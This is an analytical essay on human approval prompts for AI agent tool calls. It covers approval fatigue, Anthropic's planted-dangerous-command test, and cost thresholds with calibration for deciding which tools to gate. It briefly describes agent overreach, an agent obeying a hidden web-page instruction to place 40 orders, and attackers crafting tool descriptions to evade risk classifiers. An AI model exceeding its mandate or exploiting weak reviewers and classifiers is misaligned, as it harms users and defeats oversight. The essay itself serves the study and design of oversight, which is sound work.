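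Microsoft's *What's New in User Account Control* notes that User Account Control (UAC) in Windows Vista had only two levels of protection, on and off. Users who were tired of confirming their own changes to Windows settings could stop those prompts only by also giving up the ones that might reveal a virus. UAC also supports other protections, such as Internet Explorer's Protected Mode, which is partly why Microsoft's *User Account Control in Windows 7 Best Practices* advises against disabling it. Windows 7 added levels in between. Its default asks when a program tries to make changes but not when users change Windows settings themselves. Microsoft's *User Account Control (UAC)* explains this default as a response to customers who wanted fewer notifications.

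### Would accurate labels keep the gate on?

The argument so far assumes that people switch the gate off because of needless prompts. They might do it just to save time, and then they would leave it off even if the labels improved. A user in a hurry might turn off the prompts while an agent tidying up a database makes 50 deletions, even if every deletion is correctly labeled and wanted.

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 80.3 percent said they use them to finish tasks faster. Differences between developers explained 27.6 percent of the variation in how much autonomy they gave their agents, while differences between kinds of work, such as testing and planning, explained 2.1 percent. This suggests that personal habits matter more than the prompts a particular kind of work produces. The evidence is weak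 because the question was about supervision in general, and some developers may give more autonomy precisely because their host prompts them too often.

According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, an Anthropic study found that new Claude Code users let everything run automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with some 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9 percent of turns instead of 5 percent. Some of them seem to have switched from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in when something looked wrong. Growing irritation with the prompts could also explain the increase in automatic sessions, but users who have switched to watching the agent might keep the prompts off even if every label were correct.

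Others bypass prompts where little can go wrong. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2 percent of those asked said they were more likely to grant permission in an isolated environment. If the shop's agent works on a disposable copy of the database, H is close to zero and the gate protects almost nothing. Anthropic's bypass figure does not separate these sessions from sessions on live systems.

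However, some users clearly want to get rid of only the needless prompts. Before auto mode existed, the engineer at Nuro built his own filter, which approved the routine 90 percent of actions and sent sensitive ones to a person. Vorwerck also describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who wanted the speed of bypass mode but still checks each call by hand when he works on live infrastructure. Anthropic picked these customers to promote auto mode, so they may not be typical.

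In a study by Salerno and colleagues, 22.4 percent of survey respondents refuse to give blanket permission at all, while one interviewee sometimes goes straight to bypass mode. Better labels would mainly affect people between these extremes. Joshi reports seeing harmless requests push people toward the permissive mode, but only once. UAC use rose from 84 to 88 percent while software makers were removing needless prompts, which fits the theory that such prompts lead people to switch protections off, but a change in who was buying new computers could also explain the rise.

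A host could test this by giving a random half of its users corrected labels and counting how many in each group later switch the gate off. None of these studies did that. Without such a test, it would be a mistake to blame over-labeling for every user who switches the gate off. Suppose 25 percent of users switch it off now and 15 percent would still do so with accurate labels. Over-labeling is then responsible for 10 percentage points. If the gate prevents $5,000 of losses per user each year, over-labeling accounts for an average of $500 per user of the $1,250 in protection lost each year.

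## Approval fatigue and rubber-stamping

A gate that stays on still depends on the person who answers its prompts. The catch rate, q, is the share of unwanted calls that this person stops. The shop's calculation used a guess of one half for q. Two experiments from 2026 measured something close to q in people supervising an AI agent. In one, people stopped about 14 percent of dangerous commands, and in the other, about 60 percent of the actions that nobody had asked for.

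In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 agent systems already in use and found that 15 ask the user to approve actions while the agent works. They warn that frequent prompts turn users into "OK-button machines".

Approval fatigue is the decline in a reviewer's attention as prompts accumulate. Rubber-stamping means approving prompts without examining them. Fatigue can cause rubber-stamping, but so can haste, trust in the agent or an old habit of clicking "OK". Removing needless prompts reduces rubber-stamping only if those prompts caused it.

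### Habituation, fatigue and rare targets

Habituation is a weakening response to a repeated stimulus. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, explain it with a long-standing psychological theory. A person forms a mental model of a dialog on first seeing it. When a similar dialog appears, the brain automatically compares it with the model, and if the two match, the person relies on the model and hardly looks at the dialog. Someone who has approved `list_tables` 200 times may click "Allow" without noticing that the next dialog is for `drop_table`.

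Fatigue, in the narrow sense, is tiredness from reviewing. A tired reviewer may read every word of a SQL query and still not notice that it lacks a date limit.

The rare-target effect is the tendency to miss things that rarely appear. People searching for them come to expect to find nothing, so they need stronger evidence before they report finding one.

| Cause of the miss | What makes it worse | What should help |
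|---|---|---|
| Habituation | Many prompts that look alike | A break, or a prompt that looks different |
| Fatigue | Long stretches of demanding review | Rest |
| Rare-target effect | A tiny share of prompts that deserve a refusal | A larger share of such prompts |

Over-labeling should lower q in all of these ways, because a needless prompt looks like the others, takes effort to review and makes dangerous prompts a smaller share of the total.

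### What a 97 percent approval rate means

Users of Claude Code approve 97 percent of its permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex. But most of the prompts are probably for safe commands, which a careful reviewer would approve too.

An approval rate alone can't distinguish a careful reviewer from a careless one. Suppose 30 of every 1,000 prompts are for unwanted calls. A careful reviewer studies each prompt and refuses those 30, while a careless one reads nothing and refuses 30 at random. Both approve 97 percent of prompts, but the careful reviewer catches all the unwanted calls and the careless one catches, on average, 3 percent of them. To tell the two apart, someone has to know which calls were unwanted.

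Claude Code can also present a plan before it starts work, and users reject 39 percent of plans. Anthropic suggests the reason is that users scrutinize plans more closely. That may well be true, but a plan also contains more to disagree with. If each step had a 3 percent chance of drawing an objection, a plan with 16 independent steps would draw at least one objection 1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 39 percent of the time, even without extra scrutiny. Users may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach. The rejection rate shows that users don't accept everything the agent offers, but it is weak evidence of how carefully they read a prompt for a single command.

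### One dangerous command in 1,053 sessions

To measure q, someone has to plant a call that the reviewer should refuse. Anthropic did this with 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in a prepared environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about their answers to permission prompts. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

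The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6 percent), while the automated check in auto mode blocked 937 of them (89 percent).

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 |

These testers would have added little as a second check. They refused 15 percent of the commands that auto mode blocked, but only 5 percent of the 116 that it let through. Together, the testers and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, six more than auto mode alone.

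The comparison covers only dangerous commands. A check that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent, so the 89 percent doesn't show how much useful work auto mode would have blocked. Anthropic was also testing its own replacement for the prompts, and published the result to explain why it was making that replacement the default.

The testers' catch rate fell during a session, from about 17 percent early on to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue is the obvious explanation, but differences between testers could account for some of the decline. Testers who click quickly get through more prompts, so they may be overrepresented among those who saw the dangerous command late. Anthropic does not say whether the vendor randomized the command's position.

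Testers' poor detection of dangerous commands at the start of a session matters more than the later decline. They approved about 83 of every 100 dangerous commands early on, when few can have been tired of the prompts, and about 95 after 50 prompts. Even if accurate labels had kept every tester as fresh as at the start, the testers would still have approved about five in six dangerous commands.

### Would people do better with their own files at stake?

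The setting may explain some of these misses. The testers had no code of their own to lose, and they may have assumed that a paid study wouldn't let them wreck anything. But knowing they were being evaluated could also have made them more careful than usual.

The laboratory setting can also affect how people respond to browser warnings. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) reviews laboratory studies of the warning that appears when a browser can't verify a website's identity. In one study, 80 percent of people using Firefox clicked through the warning on their bank's website. More than 40 percent of the study's participants said the laboratory had influenced them, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. In another study, 53 percent of all participants clicked through, compared with 36 percent of those logging in with their own bank details.

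Akhawe and Felt then measured what people do outside the laboratory, using data on 25.4 million warnings that Chrome and Firefox showed to users in May and June 2013.

| Warning | Firefox users who clicked through | Chrome users who clicked through |
|---|---|---|
| Website spreads malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Website imitates another to steal passwords | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Browser can't verify the website's identity | 33.0% | 70.2% |

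Most people heeded five of these six warnings. Wang and colleagues write that users click through more than 90 percent of identity warnings without reading them, but the click-through rates in both browsers were much lower.

Firefox's identity warning had a click-through rate of 33 percent in real use, while laboratory studies of slightly older versions had found rates of 55 to 80 percent. If Anthropic's test setting inflated approvals by the same factor, the testers' 86 percent would fall to between 36 and 52 percent in real use, and q would be between about one half and two thirds. This estimate is crude because Mozilla had also reworded the warning since the laboratory studies, but it shows that 13.6 percent could be far too low an estimate of q for people working on their own systems.

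Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, on the level of deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This fits the idea that people are weak reviewers, but users chose their own mode, and some may have kept manual approval because their work was riskier. Estimating q would also require a count of the harmful calls that reviewers refused, which the data don't include.

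### Warnings that are usually wrong

The browser data suggest that people respond to how often a warning is right. Nearly every warning about malicious software or password theft was correct. The identity warning often appeared only because a website's owner had misconfigured the site, and people clicked through it much more often.

Chrome users also clicked through the most common identity warning more often and faster than a rarer one. The most common error made up 56 percent of identity warnings, and users clicked through it 81.8 percent of the time, about half within 1.7 seconds. Expired certificates made up 17.6 percent of the warnings. Users clicked through those 57.4 percent of the time, and half did so within 2.7 seconds. Akhawe and Felt interpret this as a sign of warning fatigue.

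Some of those quick clicks were probably sensible. Chrome repeated the warning at every visit, while Firefox by default remembered that the user had accepted it. Someone who opened the same badly configured office website every morning had to answer the same warning each time in Chrome, even though they had already decided how to respond. Chrome also refused to let users bypass the warning on certain important websites, which removed cases where people would have been most cautious. Akhawe and Felt estimate that this could explain up to 15 points of the 37-point gap between the two browsers.

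A prompt for an over-labeled tool is nearly always a false alarm, like the identity warning. A user who approves `list_tables` in one second has made the right decision, but the same dialog appears for `drop_table`, and the user may approve that just as quickly.

### How quickly attention declines

Vance and colleagues measured habituation in daily life. Every weekday for three weeks, 102 students installed and ranked three phone apps from an online store. The researchers had built the store but told the students it belonged to someone else. Before each download, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers had told the students to reject any app that requested one of four risky permissions, such as deleting photos, and the students had to pass a quiz on these before starting.

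At first, students rejected 87 percent of the risky apps. After three weeks, those who always saw the same warning design rejected 55 percent, while those whose warning kept changing its appearance still rejected 76 percent.

Other explanations don't fit this result well. The students saw fewer than five warnings a day on average, hardly enough to tire them. About a third of the warnings concerned risky apps, so such warnings weren't rare. Both groups had the same chance to learn that nothing bad happened after a risky download, but the group with changing warnings declined much less.

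The researchers' statistical model puts a rate on the decline. With the unchanging design, each additional warning multiplied the odds of rejecting a risky app by e^(−0.027), a drop of about 2.7 percent. The odds started at about 8 to 1 in favor of rejection. After the 71 warnings that an average student saw, they were

8 × e^(−0.027 × 71) ≈ 1.2 to 1,

or a 54 percent chance of rejection, close to the 55 percent that the researchers observed.

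The same rate also fits Anthropic's testers. They started with a catch rate of 17 percent, or odds of 0.205. After 50 dialogs, the predicted odds are 0.205 × e^(−0.027 × 50) ≈ 0.053, a catch rate of 5 percent. The match is partly luck, because the students saw their warnings over weeks and the testers saw theirs in one session. Still, two different studies suggest that 50 similar dialogs can cut the odds of a refusal to about a quarter.

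In a companion experiment, Vance and colleagues used brain scans and eye tracking to follow people's attention to warnings over five days. Attention recovered somewhat between days but still declined overall.

Habits can also carry over from one product to another. In *Trained to accept?* (2010), Böhme and Köpsell tested 12 versions of a consent dialog on 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. The more a version looked like a software license agreement, the more blindly people accepted it. Böhme and Köpsell attributed this to people having grown used to dialogs they had to accept before they could continue. A developer who installs a new host has already clicked "Allow" thousands of times elsewhere. This could explain why Anthropic's testers did so badly before the study's prompts had time to tire them.

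### Why accurate labels leave bad calls rare

The testers may also have missed the dangerous command because they had no reason to expect one. In an artificial baggage-screening task run by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of trials with a target fell from 50 to 1 percent, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for illegal items. They spotted 92 percent of the targets that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time.

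*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change.

Suppose a reviewer gives each prompt a suspicion score. Safe calls score 0 on average and dangerous ones 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. If the reviewer refuses everything above 1, they catch 84 percent of the dangerous calls and wrongly refuse 16 percent of the safe ones. If they have come to expect safe calls and refuse only above 2, they catch 50 percent and wrongly refuse 2 percent. They read just as carefully in both cases. If the reviewer were tired instead, the scores of safe and dangerous calls would overlap more, so they would miss more dangerous calls without wrongly refusing fewer safe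 ones. Anthropic reported only the answers to dangerous prompts, so we can't tell from its study whether reviewers had raised their threshold or grown tired.

Accurate labels greatly reduce the number of prompts, but they still leave the reviewer little reason to expect a bad call. Three in 100 calls to `run_query` change data. If one in 2,000 of those is unwanted, a host that asks about every call shows about 67,000 prompts for each one that should be refused. If the host asks only about calls that change data, the reviewer sees 97 percent fewer prompts, and one in 2,000 should be refused. At 0.05 percent, bad calls are still rarer than the hardest group of items in the game.

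The effect may be weaker for agent prompts than for luggage screening. In most of this research, people look for an object in a crowded picture, while a prompt presents one call to judge. Caruso and colleagues found a larger effect in experiments where people learned after every answer whether they were right. They also cite studies in which people sorted single items without such feedback. In those studies rarity had the opposite effect, and people began to count borderline cases as targets. An agent's user rarely learns whether an approval was right, although a call that runs without visible trouble may feel like confirmation. Smaller studies also tended to report larger effects, so the published average may be too high.

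### Fewer prompts, more approvals

If needless prompts wear reviewers down, people who see fewer of them should judge each one better. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a relevant experiment in which 113 people who don't work in software supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel to the airport and tasks after the trip. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks, such as booking the ride to the airport. The other seven, such as buying a $25 lounge pass and permanently deleting an old timesheet, were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for.

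One group had to approve or refuse every action. For a second group, a language model had sorted the actions in advance, letting eight necessary actions run and sending the other ten, including all the overreach, to the user. The remaining participants wrote their own rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information. Yan had set the category of each action by hand, so mistakes by the automatic labeler, which the same paper tests, could not affect the results.

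| | Every action shown | Model chose what to show | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Share of prompts about overreach | 39% | 70% | 52% |
| Overreach prompts the user approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| All overreach stopped | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |

People who set their own rules saw about 40 percent fewer prompts than people who were shown every prompt, but they approved overreach by the agent much more often. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day, and they usually said yes.

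Selection explains part of the difference in approvals. People who chose "never" for private information didn't see those prompts, so those who did were probably more willing to approve them. But the total in the last row includes the "never" rules, and this group still stopped only 39.6 percent of overreach. Even if its members had refused all 15 overreach actions that ran automatically under "allow" rules, the total would be 46 percent. Yan later added some participants to this group without random assignment, but the gap was no smaller among those who joined before then.

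Yan's data can't show why these users approved more. Writing rules may have made them feel that they had already dealt with the risk. People in all three groups reported a high sense of control, so feeling in control is a poor guide to how much a user catches.

The group whose prompts a model selected is a cleaner test of what accurate labels would do, because its members saw all seven overreach actions, as did the people who saw every prompt. The model removed eight needless prompts, which raised the share of prompts that were overreach from 39 to 70 percent. Habituation, fatigue and the rare-target effect all predict that this would improve review, but the group approved 46.1 percent of overreach, slightly more than the 40.3 percent approved by people who saw every prompt. With groups this small, the difference could easily be chance. If the margin of error is about 12 points, as in Yan's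 other comparisons, fewer prompts could still have a small benefit, but not a large one.

This result counts against the idea that reviewers immediately look harder at the remaining prompts once the needless ones are gone. It doesn't refute approval fatigue, because the whole study took about 11 minutes and 18 prompts may be too few for fatigue to develop. Anthropic's testers were at their worst after 50. Cutting prompts may keep attention from declining over a long day without improving it at the start. It could even make users less careful if they assume that a system that filters its prompts has already checked the ones it shows.

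Yan's figures also aren't exact measurements of q, because people may welcome an action they didn't ask for. Of the 34 people who saw every action, 30 let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight. Excluding that action, the group stopped 68 percent of overreach. A stricter test counts only overreach that participants had said, before the day began, the assistant should never do. In the group with its own rules, 56 prompts concerned such overreach, and participants approved 24 of them (43 percent).

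Even so, these reviewers did far better than Anthropic's testers. The reviewers read plain descriptions such as "add $12 travel insurance" instead of shell commands, and bad actions came up often. They had also just answered questions about which actions they would want an assistant to take, which may have put them on alert. No experiment has varied these conditions one at a time, so it isn't clear which matters most. A person who reads a few plainly worded prompts a day might catch around 60 percent of unwanted calls, while a developer reviewing the fiftieth shell command of the afternoon could catch closer to 5 percent.

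## The threshold when the reviewer stays attentive

Suppose a classifier gives `archive_orders` a 30 percent chance of being destructive. Whether the host should ask the reviewer before running it depends on how much a prompt burdens the reviewer, how much damage an unwanted call does, and how often the reviewer would stop an unwanted call (the catch rate, q). The calculation is simplest when q stays the same however many prompts arrive.

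### Deriving the rule

Let p be the probability that the tool is destructive, given everything the host knows about it. If the tool is destructive, a share u of its calls are unwanted, and each unwanted call that runs costs H on average. If the tool is harmless, its calls cost nothing. Without a gate, the expected cost of a call is

p × u × H.

With a gate, the user pays the prompt cost c on every call, whether or not the tool is destructive. The reviewer stops a share q of the unwanted calls, and the rest still run, so the expected cost is

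c + p × u × (1 − q) × H.

The gate is worth having when it makes the expected cost smaller. Subtracting p × u × (1 − q) × H from both expressions leaves the condition

c < p × u × q × H.

The left side is the price of one prompt, and the right side is the loss that the prompt prevents on average. Dividing by u × q × H gives the threshold

p* = c / (u × q × H),

and the host should gate the tool if p is higher than p*.

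The rule assumes that the reviewer never refuses a call the user wanted. If the reviewer sometimes does, c should include the cost of those refusals. The rule also treats each call separately, which can understate the loss. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) describes a purchasing agent that obeys an instruction hidden in a vendor's web page and places 40 overpriced orders before the monthly review. A prompt that stops the first order might also prevent the other 39, in which case H should include the losses from those orders too.

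Darapaneni and colleagues' own cost model leads to a similar rule. If errors don't spread from one action to the next, people should review every action when the expected harm per action exceeds the cost of a review, and none otherwise. This is the same condition with a reviewer who catches everything (q = 1). If errors do spread, reviewing some actions can be worthwhile even when the harm from a single action is below the review cost. Darapaneni and colleagues note that nobody has estimated the model's parameters, and the figures below are invented too.

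### A worked example

Suppose a prompt takes four seconds of a $90-an-hour developer's time, so c is $0.10. One in 1,000 calls to a destructive tool is unwanted, the average loss is $5,000, and an attentive reviewer stops 80 percent of unwanted calls. Then

p* = 0.10 / (0.001 × 0.8 × 5,000) = 0.10 / 4 = 0.025.

The host should gate any tool with more than a 2.5 percent chance of being destructive, even though at least 39 of every 40 tools just above that threshold could be harmless. For each tool, 1,000 prompts cost $100 and, if the tool is destructive, prevent an average of $4,000 in losses, so gating breaks even at a one-in-40 chance. `archive_orders`, at 30 percent, is far above the threshold.

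At the 13.6 percent catch rate of Anthropic's testers, the same 1,000 prompts prevent only $680 in losses, and the threshold rises to about 15 percent. The table shows how the threshold changes with H.

| Average loss (H) | Threshold if q = 80% | Threshold if q = 13.6% |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | Never worth a prompt | Never worth a prompt |
| $500 | 25% | Never worth a prompt |
| $5,000 | 2.5% | 15% |
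| $200,000 | 0.06% | 0.4% |

For a loss of $50 and an attentive reviewer, the formula gives a threshold of 250 percent, which no probability can reach. Even a tool that is certain to be destructive isn't worth a prompt, because each prompt costs 10 cents and prevents 4 cents of losses. The loss could be this low for a test database that a developer can rebuild in half an hour.

The threshold is also proportional to c. If c is 50 cents per prompt, as estimated earlier for a developer who is sometimes interrupted, the 2.5 percent threshold rises to 12.5 percent and the 15 percent threshold rises to 74 percent.

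### Why a high threshold doesn't make a tool safe

Severe harm lowers the threshold, and a poor reviewer raises it. If the threshold is high because H is low, the shop can let the tool run without further attention, but the danger remains if it is high because the reviewer misses most unwanted calls.

Suppose a tool is certainly destructive and each unwanted call loses $500 on average. Spread over all the tool's calls, that loss comes to 50 cents per call. A reviewer who stops 13.6 percent of the unwanted calls prevents less than 7 cents of loss per call, so a 10-cent prompt isn't worth it. If the agent makes 10,000 calls to the tool a year, the shop can expect to lose $5,000 and needs some other protection. The same comparison works for any safeguard. A backup that costs $300 a year, or 3 cents per call, and recovers 90 percent of each loss would prevent 45 cents of loss per call.

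Even when the prompt saves more than it costs, a weak reviewer leaves most of the expected loss in place. Without a gate, a `drop_table` call with an H of $5,000 has an expected cost of $5.00. An attentive reviewer cuts this to $1.10, including the prompt, but one with the testers' catch rate cuts it only to $4.42. The shop should still gate the tool, but it would gain much more by giving the agent a database account that cannot drop tables.

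### Elkan's cost-sensitive threshold

The rule for p* is a special case of an older result in machine learning. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) shows how to choose between two labels when the two errors have different costs. It can be right to act on the less likely label. For example, a bank might reasonably refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

Write C(i, j) for the cost of choosing label i when the truth is j, where 1 means destructive and 0 means harmless. Choosing "destructive" is cheaper on average when p exceeds

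p* = [C(1,0) − C(0,0)] / [C(1,0) − C(0,0) + C(0,1) − C(1,1)].

For an approval gate, the four costs are:

| | Tool is harmless | Tool is destructive |
|---|---|---|
| **Host does not gate it** | C(0,0) = 0 | C(0,1) = u × H |
| **Host gates it** | C(1,0) = c | C(1,1) = c + u × (1 − q) × H |

The numerator is c. In the denominator, the prompt cost of gating a harmless tool cancels that of gating a destructive one, leaving u × q × H. The threshold is c / (u × q × H), as before.

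C(1,1) should not be set to zero, even though gating a destructive tool is the correct decision. With zero, the formula becomes c / (c + u × H), which leaves out the reviewer's catch rate. In the example with a $5,000 loss, this gives a threshold of 2 percent, which is close to the correct threshold for the attentive reviewer but far below the correct 15 percent for the weak one. With a $50 loss, it gives 67 percent, although no tool should have a gate.

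Elkan criticized a similar entry in the cost table of a dataset of German loan applicants. The table listed a cost of 1 for rejecting a good customer and 0 for rejecting a bad one, even though rejecting either has the same effect on the bank's cash. A prompt likewise takes the same four seconds whether or not the tool is destructive.

The costs can also differ from case to case. In another of Elkan's examples, a bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent card payment and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one. If it approves a payment, it earns 2 percent of the amount when the payment is legitimate and loses the full amount when it is fraudulent. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment if the chance of fraud is above about 15 percent, and a $10,000 payment if it is above about 2 percent. A host can similarly use a different H for each tool, or for each table that a tool might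 delete, instead of one threshold for everything.

### How often agent actions are irreversible

To estimate p, a host needs a starting point, such as the overall share of tools or calls that are destructive. Three sources from 2026 report something close to this share, but their figures differ widely.

Anthropic had its model Claude classify 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents for *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Claude judged 0.8 percent to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Waghmare and Sufi rated tools instead of calls, and their draft registry puts 21.5 percent of 536 tools in the hardest-to-undo class. Stein's *How are AI agents used?* (2026) sorted 177,436 public MCP tools by whether they read, reason or act. Of these, 36 percent were "action" tools, which modify something outside the model.

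| Source | Unit | What the source counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Calls | Appears irreversible | 0.8% |
| Waghmare and Sufi | Tools | Hardest to undo | 21.5% |
| Stein | Tools | Modifies something | 36% |

Different definitions explain some of the gap. Most of Stein's action tools support medium-stakes work such as editing files, which people can often undo. The gap also depends on whether we count tools or calls. A destructive tool may go unused for weeks, and a tool that can delete data is usually called for something else. For example, 97 of every 100 `run_query` calls are lookups.

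About 80 percent of the calls behind the 0.8 percent figure came from agents that seemed to have some safeguard, such as limited permissions or required approval. Agents without safeguards might do more that can't be undone. Long coding sessions with many file edits also carry a lot of weight in the sample. Claude judged each call in isolation and could not tell real actions from tests, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

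The share could also grow. According to Stein, action tools rose from 27 percent of MCP downloads in November 2024 to 65 percent in February 2026. But downloads count installations, and some installed tools may never run.

If 0.8 percent is roughly right, a gate with perfect labels would produce about eight approval prompts a day for an agent that makes 1,000 calls a day.

None of the three sources measured u. That would require knowing which of the irreversible calls the user would have refused. A host also has to define u and p for the same unit, either the tool or the call. Suppose `run_query` deletes data in three of every 100 calls, and one call in 1,000 is an unwanted deletion. If p is the probability that the tool can delete data, u is 1 in 1,000. If p is the probability that a particular call deletes data, u is the share of deletions that are unwanted, which is 1 in 30. Combining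 a per-call p with a per-tool u would make the tool look much safer than it is.

A classifier's estimates may also need adjusting when the mix of tools changes. Elkan derived the correction for this. Suppose a developer trains a classifier on a collection in which 21.5 percent of tools are destructive, and it gives a new tool a 10 percent chance, or odds of 0.111. The tool belongs to a company where only 5 percent of tools are destructive. The corrected odds are

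0.111 × (0.05 / 0.95) / (0.215 / 0.785) ≈ 0.021,

or a probability of about 2.1 percent. The tool drops from well above the 2.5 percent threshold to just below it. The correction assumes that destructive tools look the same in both places, and so do harmless ones.

### Calibration

Because the host compares p with a fixed number, it matters whether the classifier is calibrated. A classifier is calibrated if one in ten of the tools it rates at 10 percent turn out to be destructive, and likewise for every other rating. Researchers usually measure miscalibration with expected calibration error. They group cases by the classifier's stated confidence, compare the average confidence in each group with how often the classifier was right, and average the gaps.

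Calibration alone isn't enough. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model that always states a confidence equal to its overall accuracy has no calibration error, but its confidence doesn't help separate right answers from wrong ones. A classifier that gave every tool in the draft registry a 21.5 percent chance of being in the hardest-to-undo class would have the same problem. The host would gate every tool at a threshold of 2.5 percent and none at 25 percent.

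An overconfident classifier gives probabilities that are too close to 0 or 1. Suppose it gives each tool in a group a 1 percent probability of being destructive, when 10 percent of them are. With a threshold of 2.5 percent, the host lets them all run, at an expected loss of 50 cents per call. Gating them with the attentive reviewer would have reduced the total cost to 20 cents per call. Overconfidence near 1 is harmless, because the host gates a tool with a true probability of 90 percent even if the classifier rates it at 99. When the threshold is low, the classifier's accuracy therefore matters mainly for the tools it rates as almost certainly safe.

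Language models are often systematically overconfident, and reinforcement learning can make this worse, according to *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent with themselves. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Several models did worse than a baseline that guesses at random with appropriate confidence. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested guard models, which screen text for harmful content, and found that two of the strongest classifiers, Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, gave less reliable confidence estimates than some other guard models. These tests covered exam-style questions and content moderation, so they don't show how well calibrated a model would be when it labels tools.

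A badly calibrated classifier can still be useful if it ranks tools correctly. Elkan noted that naive Bayes, a simple classifier, tends to give extreme probabilities but rank cases correctly, and he recommended using data to find a suitable cutoff. For the gate, a developer would collect tools whose behavior is known, sort them by score and find the score at which about 2.5 percent are destructive. If that score is 0.2 percent, the host should use it as the cutoff. The developer needs hundreds of checked tools, because at a rate of 2.5 percent, 100 tools contain only two or three destructive ones.

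### When nobody knows H

The most serious objection to the rule is that teams rarely know H. The team in the earlier example, which had seen only small accidents, would estimate H at $100 instead of about $5,100. With the attentive reviewer, its threshold would be 125 percent, so the team would never ask, although the right threshold is about 2.5 percent.

A team can sometimes avoid the problem by asking how large H would have to be for a prompt to pay. Rearranging the formula gives

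H = c / (p × u × q).

For `archive_orders`, with p at 30 percent and an attentive reviewer, the break-even loss is $417. The shop doesn't need to know whether an unwanted call would cost $5,000 or $500,000 if it is confident that the average is more than $417. With the weak reviewer, the break-even loss is about $2,450.

This doesn't help when plausible values fall on both sides of the break-even point, or when the loss has no clear upper limit. As H grows, p* approaches zero, and the host ends up gating every tool that isn't certain to be harmless.

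### Capping the share of missed tools

The alternative is to decide how many destructive tools the host may miss, then ask the reviewer as rarely as possible within that limit. Statisticians call this the Neyman-Pearson approach, after a method from hypothesis testing. The review *Imbalanced classification* (2020) contrasts it with cost-based rules like Elkan's, which require known costs and don't guarantee a limit on either error.

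Suppose a team wants its host to miss at most 5 percent of destructive tools. If the team picks a cutoff that just meets this limit on a sample of known destructive tools, the cutoff is about as likely to be too loose as too strict for new ones. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, tested this method on 1,000 simulated datasets, and only about half of the resulting classifiers stayed within 5 percent on new cases.

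Their solution is a stricter cutoff that has at most, say, a 5 percent chance of breaking the cap. For a cap of 5 percent, the team needs at least 59 destructive tools that were not in the classifier's training data. With exactly 59, the team sets the cutoff just below the lowest score among them, so that the host gates them all. The cutoff is too loose only if all 59 score above the lowest-scoring 5 percent of destructive tools in general, and the chance of that is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5 percent. For a cap of 1 percent, the team would need 299 tools.

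Conformal risk control, introduced by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, is less demanding. If the sample contains n destructive tools and the host would miss m of them, the team chooses the cutoff with the fewest prompts that satisfies

(m + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ 5%.

The added 1 in the numerator counts the next tool as a miss. Nineteen tools are enough for a 5 percent cap if the host misses none of them.

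The hardest-to-undo class in Waghmare and Sufi's registry contains 115 tools. If their draft ratings were correct and nobody had used these tools for training, the three methods would compare as follows.

| Method | Misses allowed among 115 tools | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Meet the cap on the sample | 5 | Nothing |
| Conformal risk control | 4 | A miss rate of at most 5% on average |
| Neyman-Pearson | 1 | A miss rate of at most 5%, with 95% confidence |

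The guarantee holds only on average, so a team that sets its cutoff once may still exceed its cap. Angelopoulos and colleagues applied their method to images of growths in the gut, with a 10 percent cap on the share of each growth it missed. The average over 1,000 trials was 9.87 percent, but the standard deviation was 1.14 percentage points, so many individual trials must have exceeded the cap.

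Both methods also assume that future tools resemble the sample. This assumption can fail when a new kind of server appears or when an attacker writes a tool's description to get a low score.

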